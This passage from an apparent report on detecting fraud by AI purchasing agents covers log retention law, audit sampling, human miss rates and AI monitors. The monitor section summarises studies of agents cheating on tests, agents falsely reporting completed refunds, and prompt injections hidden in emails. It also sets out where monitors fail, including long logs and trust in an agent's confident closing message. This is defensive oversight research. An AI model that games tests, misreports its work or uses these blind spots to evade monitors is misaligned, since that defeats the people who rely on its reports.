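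### Logs deleted before anyone looks

Agents' logs are large and may contain personal data, so organisations have reasons to delete them early. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law on keeping such logs, but it covers fewer systems than people might expect.

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the record-keeping rule in the EU AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant for identifying risks or substantial modifications to the system, or for monitoring its operation or the system once it is on the market. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. It does not mention payments or written reasoning, so a log could satisfy the article and still lack much of what a fraud investigator would want.

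The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the logs that the system generates automatically. Unless other law provides otherwise, they must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. This covers only logs under their control, which may exclude logs held by a software supplier. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

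Most purchasing agents are probably not high-risk under EU rules. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends. One route covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The other covers particular uses in eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Parts of this list appear in *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and in a note by the law firm Arthur Cox. The listed uses do not include buying software licences or paying invoices. An agent that paid vendors and also evaluated employees' performance could be covered because of the evaluations.

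For systems that are covered, the duties are still some way off. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left the logging and retention rules themselves unchanged but postponed the date from which they apply:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses in the eight sensitive areas | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

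The date for the sensitive areas had been 2 August 2026. Systems on the market or in service before the duties apply are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Six months is also short compared with how long employee fraud lasts. Only a third of the frauds in ACFE's study were discovered within six months, and the median billing scheme lasted 14 months. If the example firm deleted its logs after exactly six months and discovered the fictitious vendor after 14, it would have the agent's logs for the last 30 payments but not for the first 40, which totaled $51,200. It could probably still add up the loss from invoices and bank statements, which tax and accounting rules usually require firms to keep for years. But it would lack the agent's record of the earliest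 payments, including any hidden instruction that started the scheme.

Deleting logs early mainly damages the investigation and makes slowly developing patterns harder to recognise. A firm can still detect a scheme that is running, because each new payment produces a new log. A firm that cannot afford to keep every log could keep those of each vendor's addition and first payment for as long as it deals with the vendor, and for a few years afterwards. These logs are a small share of the total and record the decision that matters most in a fictitious-vendor case.

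### What organisations do with their logs

Several surveys suggest that many organisations log agents unevenly and seldom connect a log entry to an immediate response. The Cloud Security Alliance survey mentioned above drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. It asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| A person must approve the action | 38% |
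| The organisation requires a log entry | 24% |
| The system blocks the action automatically | 11% |

About a quarter of the respondents relied mainly on a log entry when an agent did something outside its job. That is a reasonable policy if someone reads the entry soon afterwards, but it has little effect if nobody does. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so some old agents may keep their payment permissions after everyone has stopped monitoring them.

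An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 IT and security professionals, run in September and November 2025, is less encouraging about follow-up. In it, 53% of organisations said that their agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded their intended permissions. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and an alert about an agent without an owner has no obvious recipient. Detection and response took five hours or longer at 58% of organisations. That time is hardly comparable with the twelve months that a typical employee fraud lasts, because the respondents were describing security incidents they knew about. Many of those incidents probably disrupted something, which would have made them easier to notice than a quiet payment to a fictitious vendor.

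Token Security paid for the 2026 survey and helped write its questions, and Zenity did the same for the 2025 survey. Both companies sell security products for AI agents and benefit from alarming answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Two other firms, with less direct links to one product, also report weak records. Deloitte, a consultancy, found that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents. Its examples of such governance included clear limits on decisions, real-time monitoring and audit trails covering the full chain of an agent's actions, so the share without an audit trail could be well below 80%. IDC (2026), a market research company, argues that there is often no record of what an agent did.

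If IDC is right, fully logged agents are still uncommon, and many firms could improve detection just by recording more. For a firm that already has complete logs, the share of its agents' payment records that a person or program reads matters more, but none of these surveys reports it.

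## How much people can review, and how well they look

If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read an agent's records for one purchase, the example firm's 2% sample of 200 purchases takes about 33 hours a month. Reviewing all 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, or full-time work for ten or eleven people. Most firms will therefore have people check only a sample, even if software screens every payment.

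A review of a sample can miss improper payments because the sample leaves them out or because the reviewer examines one and sees nothing wrong. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of listed US companies, distinguishes these problems. Sampling risk is the possibility that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than checking every item would. Nonsampling risk covers all other errors, including an auditor's failure to recognise a misstatement in a document they examined. A larger sample reduces sampling risk but not nonsampling risk.

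### The chance of catching at least one payment

Let s be the share of purchases in the sample, and r the chance that a reviewer who reads an improper payment recognises it. If the firm logs every payment, reads everything it samples and follows up every finding, the five-step product given earlier reduces to s × r, so a given improper payment escapes with probability 1 − sr. If there are k improper payments in a month, and catching or missing one has no effect on the others, then all of them escape with probability (1 − sr)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

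P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − sr)ᵏ

Reviewers usually need to catch only one improper payment to find the related ones. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit sampling, notes that auditors who find errors with a common feature may decide to look for every other item that has it. For example, a reviewer who recognises one invoice from a fictitious vendor can find all the other payments to that vendor in minutes.

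With perfect recognition, the example firm's monthly chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and its cumulative chance passes 50% in the seventh month. With 50% recognition, as calculated earlier, the figures are 4.9% and the fourteenth month. A convenient approximation for this median wait, in months, is

median wait ≈ 0.69 / (k × s × r)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The next table gives the month in which the cumulative chance passes 50%, for five fictitious payments a month and several sizes of sample.

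| Purchases reviewed each month | Perfect recognition | 50% recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | Month 14 | Month 28 |
| 200 (2%) | Month 7 | Month 14 |
| 500 (5%) | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| 1,000 (10%) | Month 2 | Month 3 |

The 14-month estimate matches ACFE's median for billing schemes only by coincidence. It assumes a 2% sample, 50% recognition and five payments a month, and other plausible assumptions give anything from two months to more than two years.

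How soon reviewers find fictitious payments depends on the share of purchases they read, not the number. Suppose the firm's agents start making 100,000 purchases a month, still including five fictitious payments, and the reviewers still read 200. The sample is now 0.2% of purchases, and the median wait rises from 14 months to more than eleven years. IAASA says that sample size hardly depends on population size when the population is large. That is correct for estimating how common errors are, but not for finding five particular payments.

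The formula also keeps the earlier assumption that missing one payment doesn't make a reviewer more likely to miss the next. *Errors in visual search*, a set of experiments on why people overlook things, supports this for clearly visible targets, which people missed almost completely at random. When targets were harder to see, people were more likely to miss the same ones every time.

That difference matters a great deal for a repeated scheme. Suppose reviewers always recognise half of all fictitious vendors and never recognise the other half. Their average recognition rate is still 50%, but the firm's chance of having caught the scheme after fourteen months is 38%, instead of just over 50%, and it never passes 50% however long the firm waits. A convincing fictitious vendor may well be one that reviewers never recognise.

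### Large thefts, small thefts and the choice of sample

In a simple random sample, every purchase has the same chance of being selected. The main advantage is that the firm doesn't need to guess where the misconduct is. The firm can also estimate how common errors are among all its purchases, although the estimate is very rough for rare errors. If reviewers find one false $1,280 payment in a 2% sample, they would usually project a loss of $1,280 / 0.02, or $64,000 a month, which is ten times what the example firm is losing.

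Picking every fiftieth purchase from a random starting point is simpler and usually works as well. But IAASA warns that the interval must not match a pattern in the data, and software makes such patterns more likely. If an agent pays the same fifty vendors in the same order every week, a reviewer who checks every fiftieth payment will see only one vendor.

Simple random sampling is much more likely to catch a theft split into many small payments than one made in a single large payment. If someone steals $6,400 in one payment, the example firm has a 1% chance of catching it, and sampling later months' purchases won't help unless the theft is repeated. If someone steals the same amount in a hundred payments of $64, the firm has a 63% chance of catching at least one of them.

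Weighting the sample by value removes this difference. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor samples individual dollars and examines the purchases that contain them. If the firm's 10,000 purchases total $5 million, an auditor who samples 200 dollars takes one in every 25,000. A $1,280 payment then has a 5.1% chance of selection instead of 2%, and a purchase of $25,000 or more is certain to be selected.

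The table compares the two methods for $6,400 stolen in one month, with 200 draws and 50% recognition.

| How the thief divides the $6,400 | Simple random sample | Sample weighted by value |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of $6,400 | 1.0% | 12.8% |
| Five payments of $1,280 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| A hundred payments of $64 | 63.4% | 12.0% |

With weighting, the chance of catching the thief depends almost entirely on the total stolen, so the thief gains nothing by splitting it into smaller payments or taking it all at once. For the fictitious vendor, weighting shortens the median wait from fourteen months to six. It helps because the false payments are larger than the average purchase, which is $500 in this example. If the average were $2,000, weighting would make the wait longer.

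The PCAOB also tells auditors to examine every item for which they aren't willing to accept sampling risk, such as one that could by itself make an account materially wrong. The example firm could review all purchases above $20,000 and sample the rest.

These standards, though, are meant for checking whether financial statements are materially wrong, not for catching thieves. The fictitious vendor costs the example firm $76,800 a year, about 0.13% of its $60 million in purchases, so an auditor could reasonably miss it and still be right about the accounts.

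### Discovery sampling and selection by risk

Discovery sampling is closer to what the firm needs. GAO's *Statistical Sampling* describes it as a way to draw a sample that has a chosen probability of including at least one item of a very rare kind, and mentions detecting fraud and the avoidance of internal controls as typical uses. The auditor chooses an intolerable rate of fraud and the probability of finding at least one case if fraud is that common, then looks up the sample size in a published table.

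In GAO's example, an auditor has 500 items and wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of them (five items) are wrong. That takes a sample of 225, or 45% of the items. The example firm also has five bad payments, but among 10,000 purchases a month, and it needs to review about the same share, some 4,500 a month. To rule out a fraud rate of 1%, or 100 false payments a month, it would need only about 300 reviews. Discovery sampling is therefore practical when the fraud rate to be ruled out is fairly high, and the fictitious vendor's rate of 0.05% is far below that.

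Its attraction is that an auditor who finds no bad items in the sample can still say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the intolerable one. But GAO's table covers only the chance that the sample includes a bad item. If the firm's reviewers read 4,500 purchases and recognise half of the false ones among them, they will find nothing in about 28% of months with five false payments. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they would have to read about 9,000 purchases. If they recognised 40% of the false payments, reading all 10,000 purchases would give them only a 92% chance.

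Reviewers can find rare misconduct with the least effort by looking where it is most likely. IAASA allows auditors to divide a population into groups by a characteristic that indicates higher risk, and a firm can do the same with its purchases. Payments to recently added vendors and payments just below an approval limit are obvious high-risk groups. Suppose 500 of the example firm's monthly purchases go to vendors added in the past year, and the fictitious vendor is one of them. If the reviewers draw their whole sample of 200 purchases from this group, their monthly chance of catching at least one false payment is 67%, compared with 4.9% for a simple random sample.

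Reviewers who check only new vendors have no chance of catching a fictitious vendor that has been on the list for two years. IAASA also points out that results from one group can't be applied to the others, so a month without problems among new vendors is no evidence that the old ones are legitimate. An agent could also learn a fixed rule and avoid triggering it.

Most firms should probably combine the methods. If the reviewers check 150 purchases from the new vendors and 50 at random from the other 9,500, they have a 56% monthly chance of catching a new fictitious vendor and a 1.3% chance of catching an old one. The random sample is too small to find much, but over a few years it shows the firm whether its ideas about risk are badly wrong.

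All of these methods work poorly for split purchases if the reviewer reads single payments. A simple random sample of 2% includes both halves of a given split only about one time in 2,500, and one half looks like an ordinary order. A reviewer could instead sample larger units, by picking a vendor at random and reading everything the agent bought from it that month, or by picking a stretch of the agent's log and reading it from beginning to end. Auditors generally avoid samples of consecutive items because neighbouring items tend to be alike, which makes them a poor basis for conclusions about the whole. But consecutive items are useful for finding splits, because the reviewer can see similar payments together.

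### People miss what they rarely see

The 50% recognition rate is an assumption. Most of the relevant experiments used pictures rather than payments, and they show that people overlook rare things more often than common ones.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, and varied how often a tool was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their main result was that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When some targets were more common than others in the same test, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones.

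Later researchers found similar results in more realistic settings. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session. This experiment is the most informative for a firm because the radiologists were professionals doing their ordinary job and the images were the same both times.

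Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of trials from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The example firm's fictitious payments are also this rare, at 0.05% of purchases.

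People who watch for events over time miss them at similar rates. In a simulation of video surveillance reported in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, participants missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 appeared. Many of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

The last column of the next table shows the example firm's median wait if its reviewers recognised false payments as often as these people recognised rare targets.

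| Task | Recognised when common | Recognised when rare | Example firm's median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered pictures | 93% | 70% | Month 10 |
| Cancers in mammograms | 88% | 70% | Month 10 |
| Illegal items in a phone game | 92% | 27% | Month 26 |
| Threats on surveillance video | 75% | 55% | Month 13 |

The range is wide, but 50% lies well inside it. These figures also conflict with a statement in the PCAOB's AS 2315 that adequate planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. Radiologists have long training and work in organised screening services, yet they still missed nearly a third of the cancers. The AS 2315 paragraph is due to change on 15 December 2026.

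### Why reviewers miss more

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they become more reluctant to report them, and much less because they become worse at seeing them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

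A simple model shows how such a shift could affect a payment reviewer. Suppose the reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each purchase. These levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for proper purchases and on 2 for improper ones. The reviewer questions every purchase that raises suspicion above some threshold.

With a threshold of 1, the reviewer recognises 84% of the improper payments and wrongly questions 16% of the proper ones. In a month's sample of 200, this leads to about 32 unnecessary inquiries and almost never uncovers a real case. A reviewer tired of annoying colleagues may raise the threshold to 2, which reduces the unnecessary inquiries to about five but lowers the recognition rate to 50%. This is a sensible response to the workload, and the reviewer is still as able to tell improper payments from proper ones, but the fictitious vendor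 now goes undetected for much longer.

People also miss rare targets for reasons other than caution. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often knew a target was present but had already pressed the wrong button, and that they caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not eliminate the effect of rarity. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Hasty button presses probably matter little for invoices, which people read slowly, but drifting attention could easily be worse after the hundredth proper invoice of the day.

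Laboratory results may also exaggerate the problem. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was considerably larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. An invoice reviewer rarely learns that, because a false invoice that gets through looks just like a proper one. The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because researchers left weaker results unpublished. However, few studies used targets as rare as the example firm's false payments.

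Without feedback, people may make the opposite mistake. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time and, as one category became rarer, began to count more borderline items as belonging to it. A payment reviewer who rarely sees fraud might similarly start treating a missing receipt as serious. That would produce more false alarms without necessarily exposing the fictitious vendor.

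### What helps reviewers notice

Researchers have found the effect hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt helped people find more of the rare targets. It mixed short bursts, in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, into longer periods without feedback. It also increased false alarms.

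A firm could copy this by giving its reviewers a batch of 20 purchases every week, half of them harmless imitations of false invoices, and then telling them which ones they missed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, known test targets with feedback reduced misses, but the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of target. Reviewers who practise on invoices from fictitious consultants may therefore not get much better at noticing private purchases.

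The traditional alternative to inserting test cases is to have two people read each purchase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports a simulated screening task in which inserting test cases did no better than double reading. If each reviewer recognises half of the improper payments and their misses are independent, two reviewers together recognise 75%. But in the same number of hours they can cover only 1% of purchases instead of 2%, so s × r falls from 0.01 to 0.0075, and the firm would do better to have them read different purchases. Double reading is worthwhile mainly when the second person knows something the first does not, such as whether the consultant ever turned up.

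Telling reviewers exactly what to look for may be more effective. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched both for specific objects and for any member of a broad category. When the category's members were the rarer targets, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. When both kinds were equally common, the gap narrowed to 23% against 9%, so rarity explains only part of the difference. "Anything improper" is a very broad category, and a reviewer with a short list of specific targets, such as "a vendor whose bank account is also on the payroll", will probably miss less of what the list covers.

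### From pictures to payment records

A person searching an X-ray for a knife has all the information needed to answer correctly, but a payment record may contain no sign of the problem, as with the fake consultant who was already on the approved list.

When a fictitious vendor leaves no trace in the record, the impressions of proper and improper payments in the model above have the same average. The recognition rate then equals the false-positive rate wherever the reviewer puts the threshold. Someone who questions 5% of all purchases will question 5% of the fictitious ones, and only information from outside the log will change that, not better attention or more practice. The picture experiments are therefore a poor guide to such vendors.

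They are more relevant when the log contains evidence that a reader could overlook, such as an approval limit that the agent looked up just before splitting an order. Reading a log is closer to watching a stream than to inspecting one picture, and *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people also miss the rarer target more often in continuous search. But the experiments involved simple judgements that took seconds. Payment reviewers can stop, look something up and come back the next day, so their recognition rate could be higher than any in the table.

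### The agent's own explanation

An employee usually justifies an expense claim in a few words, while an agent can write several clear paragraphs for every purchase, citing the policy, the request and the prices it compared. These longer justifications could make a reviewer better or worse at recognising misconduct.

Reviewers may defer too readily to the agent. Automation bias is people's tendency to go along with an automated system even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it, and to overlook problems the system has not pointed out. Researchers have observed it among radiologists and people using flight simulators. In some experiments with AI advice, adding an explanation made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

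Approving payments seems likely to encourage such deference, because approval takes one click, while an objection means writing to someone and perhaps delaying their work. A good explanation also answers the questions that might have led the reviewer to object. But a fluent explanation, like innocent reasoning in the log, is weak evidence of honesty, because a language model can write one for nearly any purchase, whereas an employee's clumsy explanation can reveal a lie.

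A long explanation may help a reviewer because it contains more claims to check. "Consulting services, March" gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. "Two days of site inspection at the Denver warehouse, requested by the facilities manager" includes a place and a person, so one phone call may settle whether the work took place.

Which effect is larger depends on how the reviewer uses the agent's explanation. Suppose a reviewer would question half of the false payments after seeing only the invoice and the vendor's details. If the reviewer then drops 40% of those questions after reading the explanation, the recognition rate falls to 30%, and the example firm's median wait grows from 14 months to 24. If instead the reviewer checks one claim in each explanation with someone not involved in the purchase, and this raises the recognition rate to 80%, the wait falls to nine months.

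A simple precaution is to show reviewers the invoice, the vendor's details and the proof of delivery, and have them write down any doubts before they open the agent's explanation. They can then use the explanation as a list of things to verify. But if the extra reading adds five minutes to a ten-minute review, the same staff can cover 133 purchases a month instead of 200, and the recognition rate must rise from 50% to 75% for them to catch as many bad purchases as before.

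## What AI monitors add, and where they fail

Reading the records of all 10,000 monthly purchases at the example firm would take ten or eleven people working full time. A monitor is an AI system that reads another agent's log and flags suspicious parts. It can read all the records, so people only have to look at what it flags. In the five-step calculation, it raises the chance that someone selects a fictitious payment for review, which is 2% under random sampling. How much it helps depends on how well it tells improper purchases from proper ones. Even a low error rate on proper purchases matters, because there are so many of these purchases.

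### How a monitor scores a log

Most of these monitors are language models with written instructions. The model receives the log of a purchase and a description of what counts as misconduct, and it returns a score, say from 1 to 10. Ordinary software then passes every case that scores at or above a threshold to a person.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a system like this to search for AI models that had cheated on tests. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a version in which three models each read a test transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and information about the intended solution. For each kind of cheating it finds, a model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI reported the cases with an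 average confidence of at least 5. A version for purchasing could list fictitious vendors, private purchases and split orders, and include the firm's spending policy.

A duplicate-invoice check is a fixed rule that flags two invoices with the same vendor, number and amount. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time, and makes the reason for each flag clear. But if the vendor resubmits invoice 1047 as 1047-A, the check misses it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, found the same weakness when they looked for AI models that had refused a task. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" and found a few refusals, but missed other models' refusals, which used different words. Rules can also flag innocent cases. In *Truthgate* (2026), a test of ways to catch cheating by coding agents, one rule flagged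 a variable called "nc" because a networking program has the same name.

A firm can use both rules and a language model to monitor an agent. Rules are better for exact comparisons, such as matching the log against the bank's list of payments, while a language model is more useful for questions such as whether the agent had already seen Wednesday's request when it placed Monday's order.

### False alarms outnumber real ones

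Suppose a monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, so it flags 90% of improper purchases and 1% of proper ones. The example firm has 5 improper purchases a month and 9,995 proper ones. On average, the monitor flags

5 × 0.90 + 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 4.5 + 100

purchases, and only about one flag in 23 is right. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to settle each case, the flags take about 26 hours a month. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about 10 false alarms beside the same 4.5 true ones, and the work would take less than 4 hours.

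Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only one true alarm every two months, so a buyer comparing monitors should ask about the false-positive rate first.

Even the less accurate monitor is much better than a random sample, if it really does detect 90%. The firm's 2% sample takes about 33 hours a month and has a 4.9% monthly chance of exposing the fictitious vendor, when reviewers recognise half of the false payments they read. If the same reviewers spent 26 hours on the monitor's flags, their chance would be

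1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.5)⁵ ≈ 95%

But if the vendor's paperwork either convinces the reviewers every time or never does, the chance is closer to 50%.

Banks use software to screen transactions for signs of money laundering, and people in the industry commonly estimate that more than 90% of the alerts are false. This rule of thumb may overstate the errors, because an investigator can close an alert without establishing that the customer was innocent. But even good software can produce mostly false alerts. The example firm's monitor wrongly flags only one proper purchase in a hundred, yet 96% of its alerts are false.

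### Review capacity sets the threshold

As with a human reviewer, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed improper payments. A firm can choose the threshold based on the hours its reviewers have. Ten hours a month is enough to review 40 cases, which leaves room for about 35 false alarms, or a false-positive rate of roughly 0.36%. The firm can score a past month's purchases and set the threshold so that about 40 of them exceed it. It doesn't need to know how common misconduct is, because nearly all of the purchases are proper. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) recommend the same approach in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using review capacity to set the tolerable false-positive rate and then the scores of harmless cases to set the threshold.

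The number of improper payments that remain above the threshold depends on how well the monitor's scores separate them from proper ones. Researchers often summarise this separation with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen improper payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen proper one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. The next table shows the detection rate for three values of AUROC, using the two bell curves from the model of a human reviewer.

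| False-positive rate | False alarms a month | AUROC 0.65 | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 23% | 85% | 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 4% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5% | 22% | 58% |

In this model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 finds only half of the improper payments when the firm can tolerate a hundred false alarms. Detecting 90% of them takes an AUROC of about 0.995 at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.999 at a rate of 0.1%. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.95 and caught 94% of the harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 10%, where the model predicts 85%.

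Some monitors have no usable threshold. If a monitor gives its top score to 3% of proper purchases, then flagging only the top score still produces 300 false alarms a month, or 75 hours of work. Dubois and colleagues warn that language models' scores tend to cluster at particular values, often the extremes. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, one monitor gave the maximum score to about a quarter of the harmless transcripts. Another had a false-positive rate of at least 63% on one kind of attack, whatever the threshold.

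Averaging several scores for each case can help by breaking ties. CAISI averages scores from three models, and Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers from the same model for most of their monitors. If ties remain, the firm can review a random selection of the top-scoring cases. If those cases include 90% of the fictitious payments and reviewers have time for 40 of them, each fictitious payment has about a 12% chance of review. That is much lower than 90%, but thirty times the chance it would have if reviewers picked 40 purchases at random.

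### How well monitors have done in tests

None of the tests below used a firm's real purchase records, so they are only indirect evidence about spending misconduct. But they show which kinds of misbehaviour a monitor finds easily, and the results vary widely.

*Truthgate* reports the most encouraging figures. Its coding agents worked on impossible tasks and could appear to succeed only by cheating. A language model that read the full record caught all 55 cheating runs and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest ones. It did equally well when it read only the agent's final report.

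That last result suggests that the task was easy. A person checked a subset of 46 cheating runs, and the agent's own report disclosed the cheating in every one. A monitor needs little skill to detect an agent that admits what it did. An agent that conceals its misspending will seldom admit it in its report, although its written reasoning may still reveal it.

The false-positive rate of 5 in 202, or 2.5%, would also give the example firm about 250 false alarms a month, which would take more than 60 hours to review. Because the sample is small, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 5.7%. Even a monitor that flagged none of 202 honest runs could have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires around 3,000 proper cases with no false alarms. The example firm makes that many purchases in nine or ten days,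 so it can measure false positives on its own data fairly quickly. Measuring detection is much harder because the firm has so few improper payments.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested monitors on a problem closer to this one: agents that tell a customer they have processed a refund or changed a booking when the database shows they haven't. He used 9,876 transcripts from simulated customer service and 1,879 from a test with imitation apps for shopping, payments and similar tasks. On samples of the customer-service transcripts, none of five language models exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 with any of the instructions he tried. The best result on samples of the app transcripts was 0.54. According to the table above, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.65 would find about 4% of the fictitious payments at a false-positive rate of 1%.

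The language models failed largely because they relied on the agent's confident closing message. They rated a task as more complete when that message contained phrases typical of a finished job, whether or not the task was finished. In the app test, which had no closing messages, they seem to have taken a long series of actions as a sign of success. Giving the monitor checklists, explicit instructions to verify changes to the database, or the full task specification didn't solve the problem.

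Advani got better results from much simpler software, small statistical classifiers trained on word patterns and sequences of actions. On tasks they hadn't seen in training, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 for customer service and 0.95 for the apps. When both methods could flag the same number of cases, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false reports as the best language model. But they were trained on hundreds of labelled false reports, and a firm that has never caught its agent paying a fictitious vendor has no such examples. A classifier trained on false refunds may also not recognise false invoices. The language models tested are no longer the best available, so a current one might do better.

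A monitor's accuracy can depend more on what it is told to judge than on which model it uses. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, some of which contained a harmful instruction hidden in an email or another tool result. A monitor that judged the intent of the requests had an AUROC of 0.52 on these, which is close to chance. When the same model read the same history but judged the agent's latest action, the AUROC rose to 0.985 and it caught 99.7% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. If an invoice might contain a hidden instruction, a firm should therefore have the monitor check whether the agent ought to have made the payment, as well as whether its owner's request looks legitimate.

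In the study's other kind of attack, which resembles a split purchase, a user divides a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests and makes them one after another. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of these cases at the same false-positive limit, and one that was given the whole history and judged the agent's action caught 94%. This is some reason to expect that monitors can connect the two halves of a split order if they are given both. However, a 10% false-positive rate would give the example firm a thousand false alarms a month, and the study's main results don't cover stricter limits.

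Pramod and colleagues also tested transcripts in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. Most of the models flagged between 28% and 48% of these, even when the instructions focused on the agent's actions. Some of these false alarms could be useful to a firm. If an agent declines to pay a fake invoice and the monitor flags the case anyway, the firm learns that someone is sending it fake invoices.

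CAISI monitored real test logs and found few cases of cheating. Among 498 programming tasks, it found five that one model had passed by tailoring its code to the tests, and two where another had looked up a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix. People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but CAISI says its tool may have missed others. It gives no detection or false-positive rate, so these counts don't show how much cheating there was.

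CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* is more useful as advice on reducing false alarms. The developers started with monitors that flagged too much, then read the flagged cases and refined the definitions. The monitors became much more reliable when they received the intended solution to each task, and made fewer false accusations when the rules for the test agent were clearer. A spending policy that lists which purchases need approval, and from whom, gives the monitor something to compare the log with, whereas "use good judgement" will probably produce a lot of false alarms.

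None of this helps if the log contains no evidence. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors on transcripts designed to give no clue to which of two classes was the right answer. Their accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, whether the transcript had 2 turns or 64. So the 90% detection rate in the arithmetic above is realistic for the fake consultant already on the approved list only if the monitor also receives outside evidence, such as proof of delivery.

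### Long logs

Monitors tend to get worse as logs get longer. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger gave three leading models (Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1) transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous. The models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity (several long novels' worth of text) than when it appeared alone. Periodic reminders of the task within the transcript helped, but only partly.

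The effect differs a lot between models. In *The Oversight Gap*, two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions, when they had enough information to answer, but barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. A firm that tests a monitor on single purchases and then has it review a month of activity at a time could therefore badly misjudge the monitor's detection rate.

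Dubois and colleagues recommend breaking long transcripts into smaller units and having the monitor cite the passages that support its claims, since models sometimes report things that aren't there. But a monitor that reads purchases one at a time will usually miss split orders, just as a person would. A reasonable compromise is to run it once on each purchase and once on each vendor's purchases for the month. That roughly doubles the amount of text it reads, but it's still less than rereading the whole history after every new message. With 40 messages of equal length, that would mean reading about twenty times as much text as reading each message once.

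### Two monitors that miss the same payments

If one monitor misses 10% of improper payments, a second one might catch what the first misses. When their errors are independent, both miss only 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. When they miss exactly the same payments, the second adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 10%. For two monitors with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

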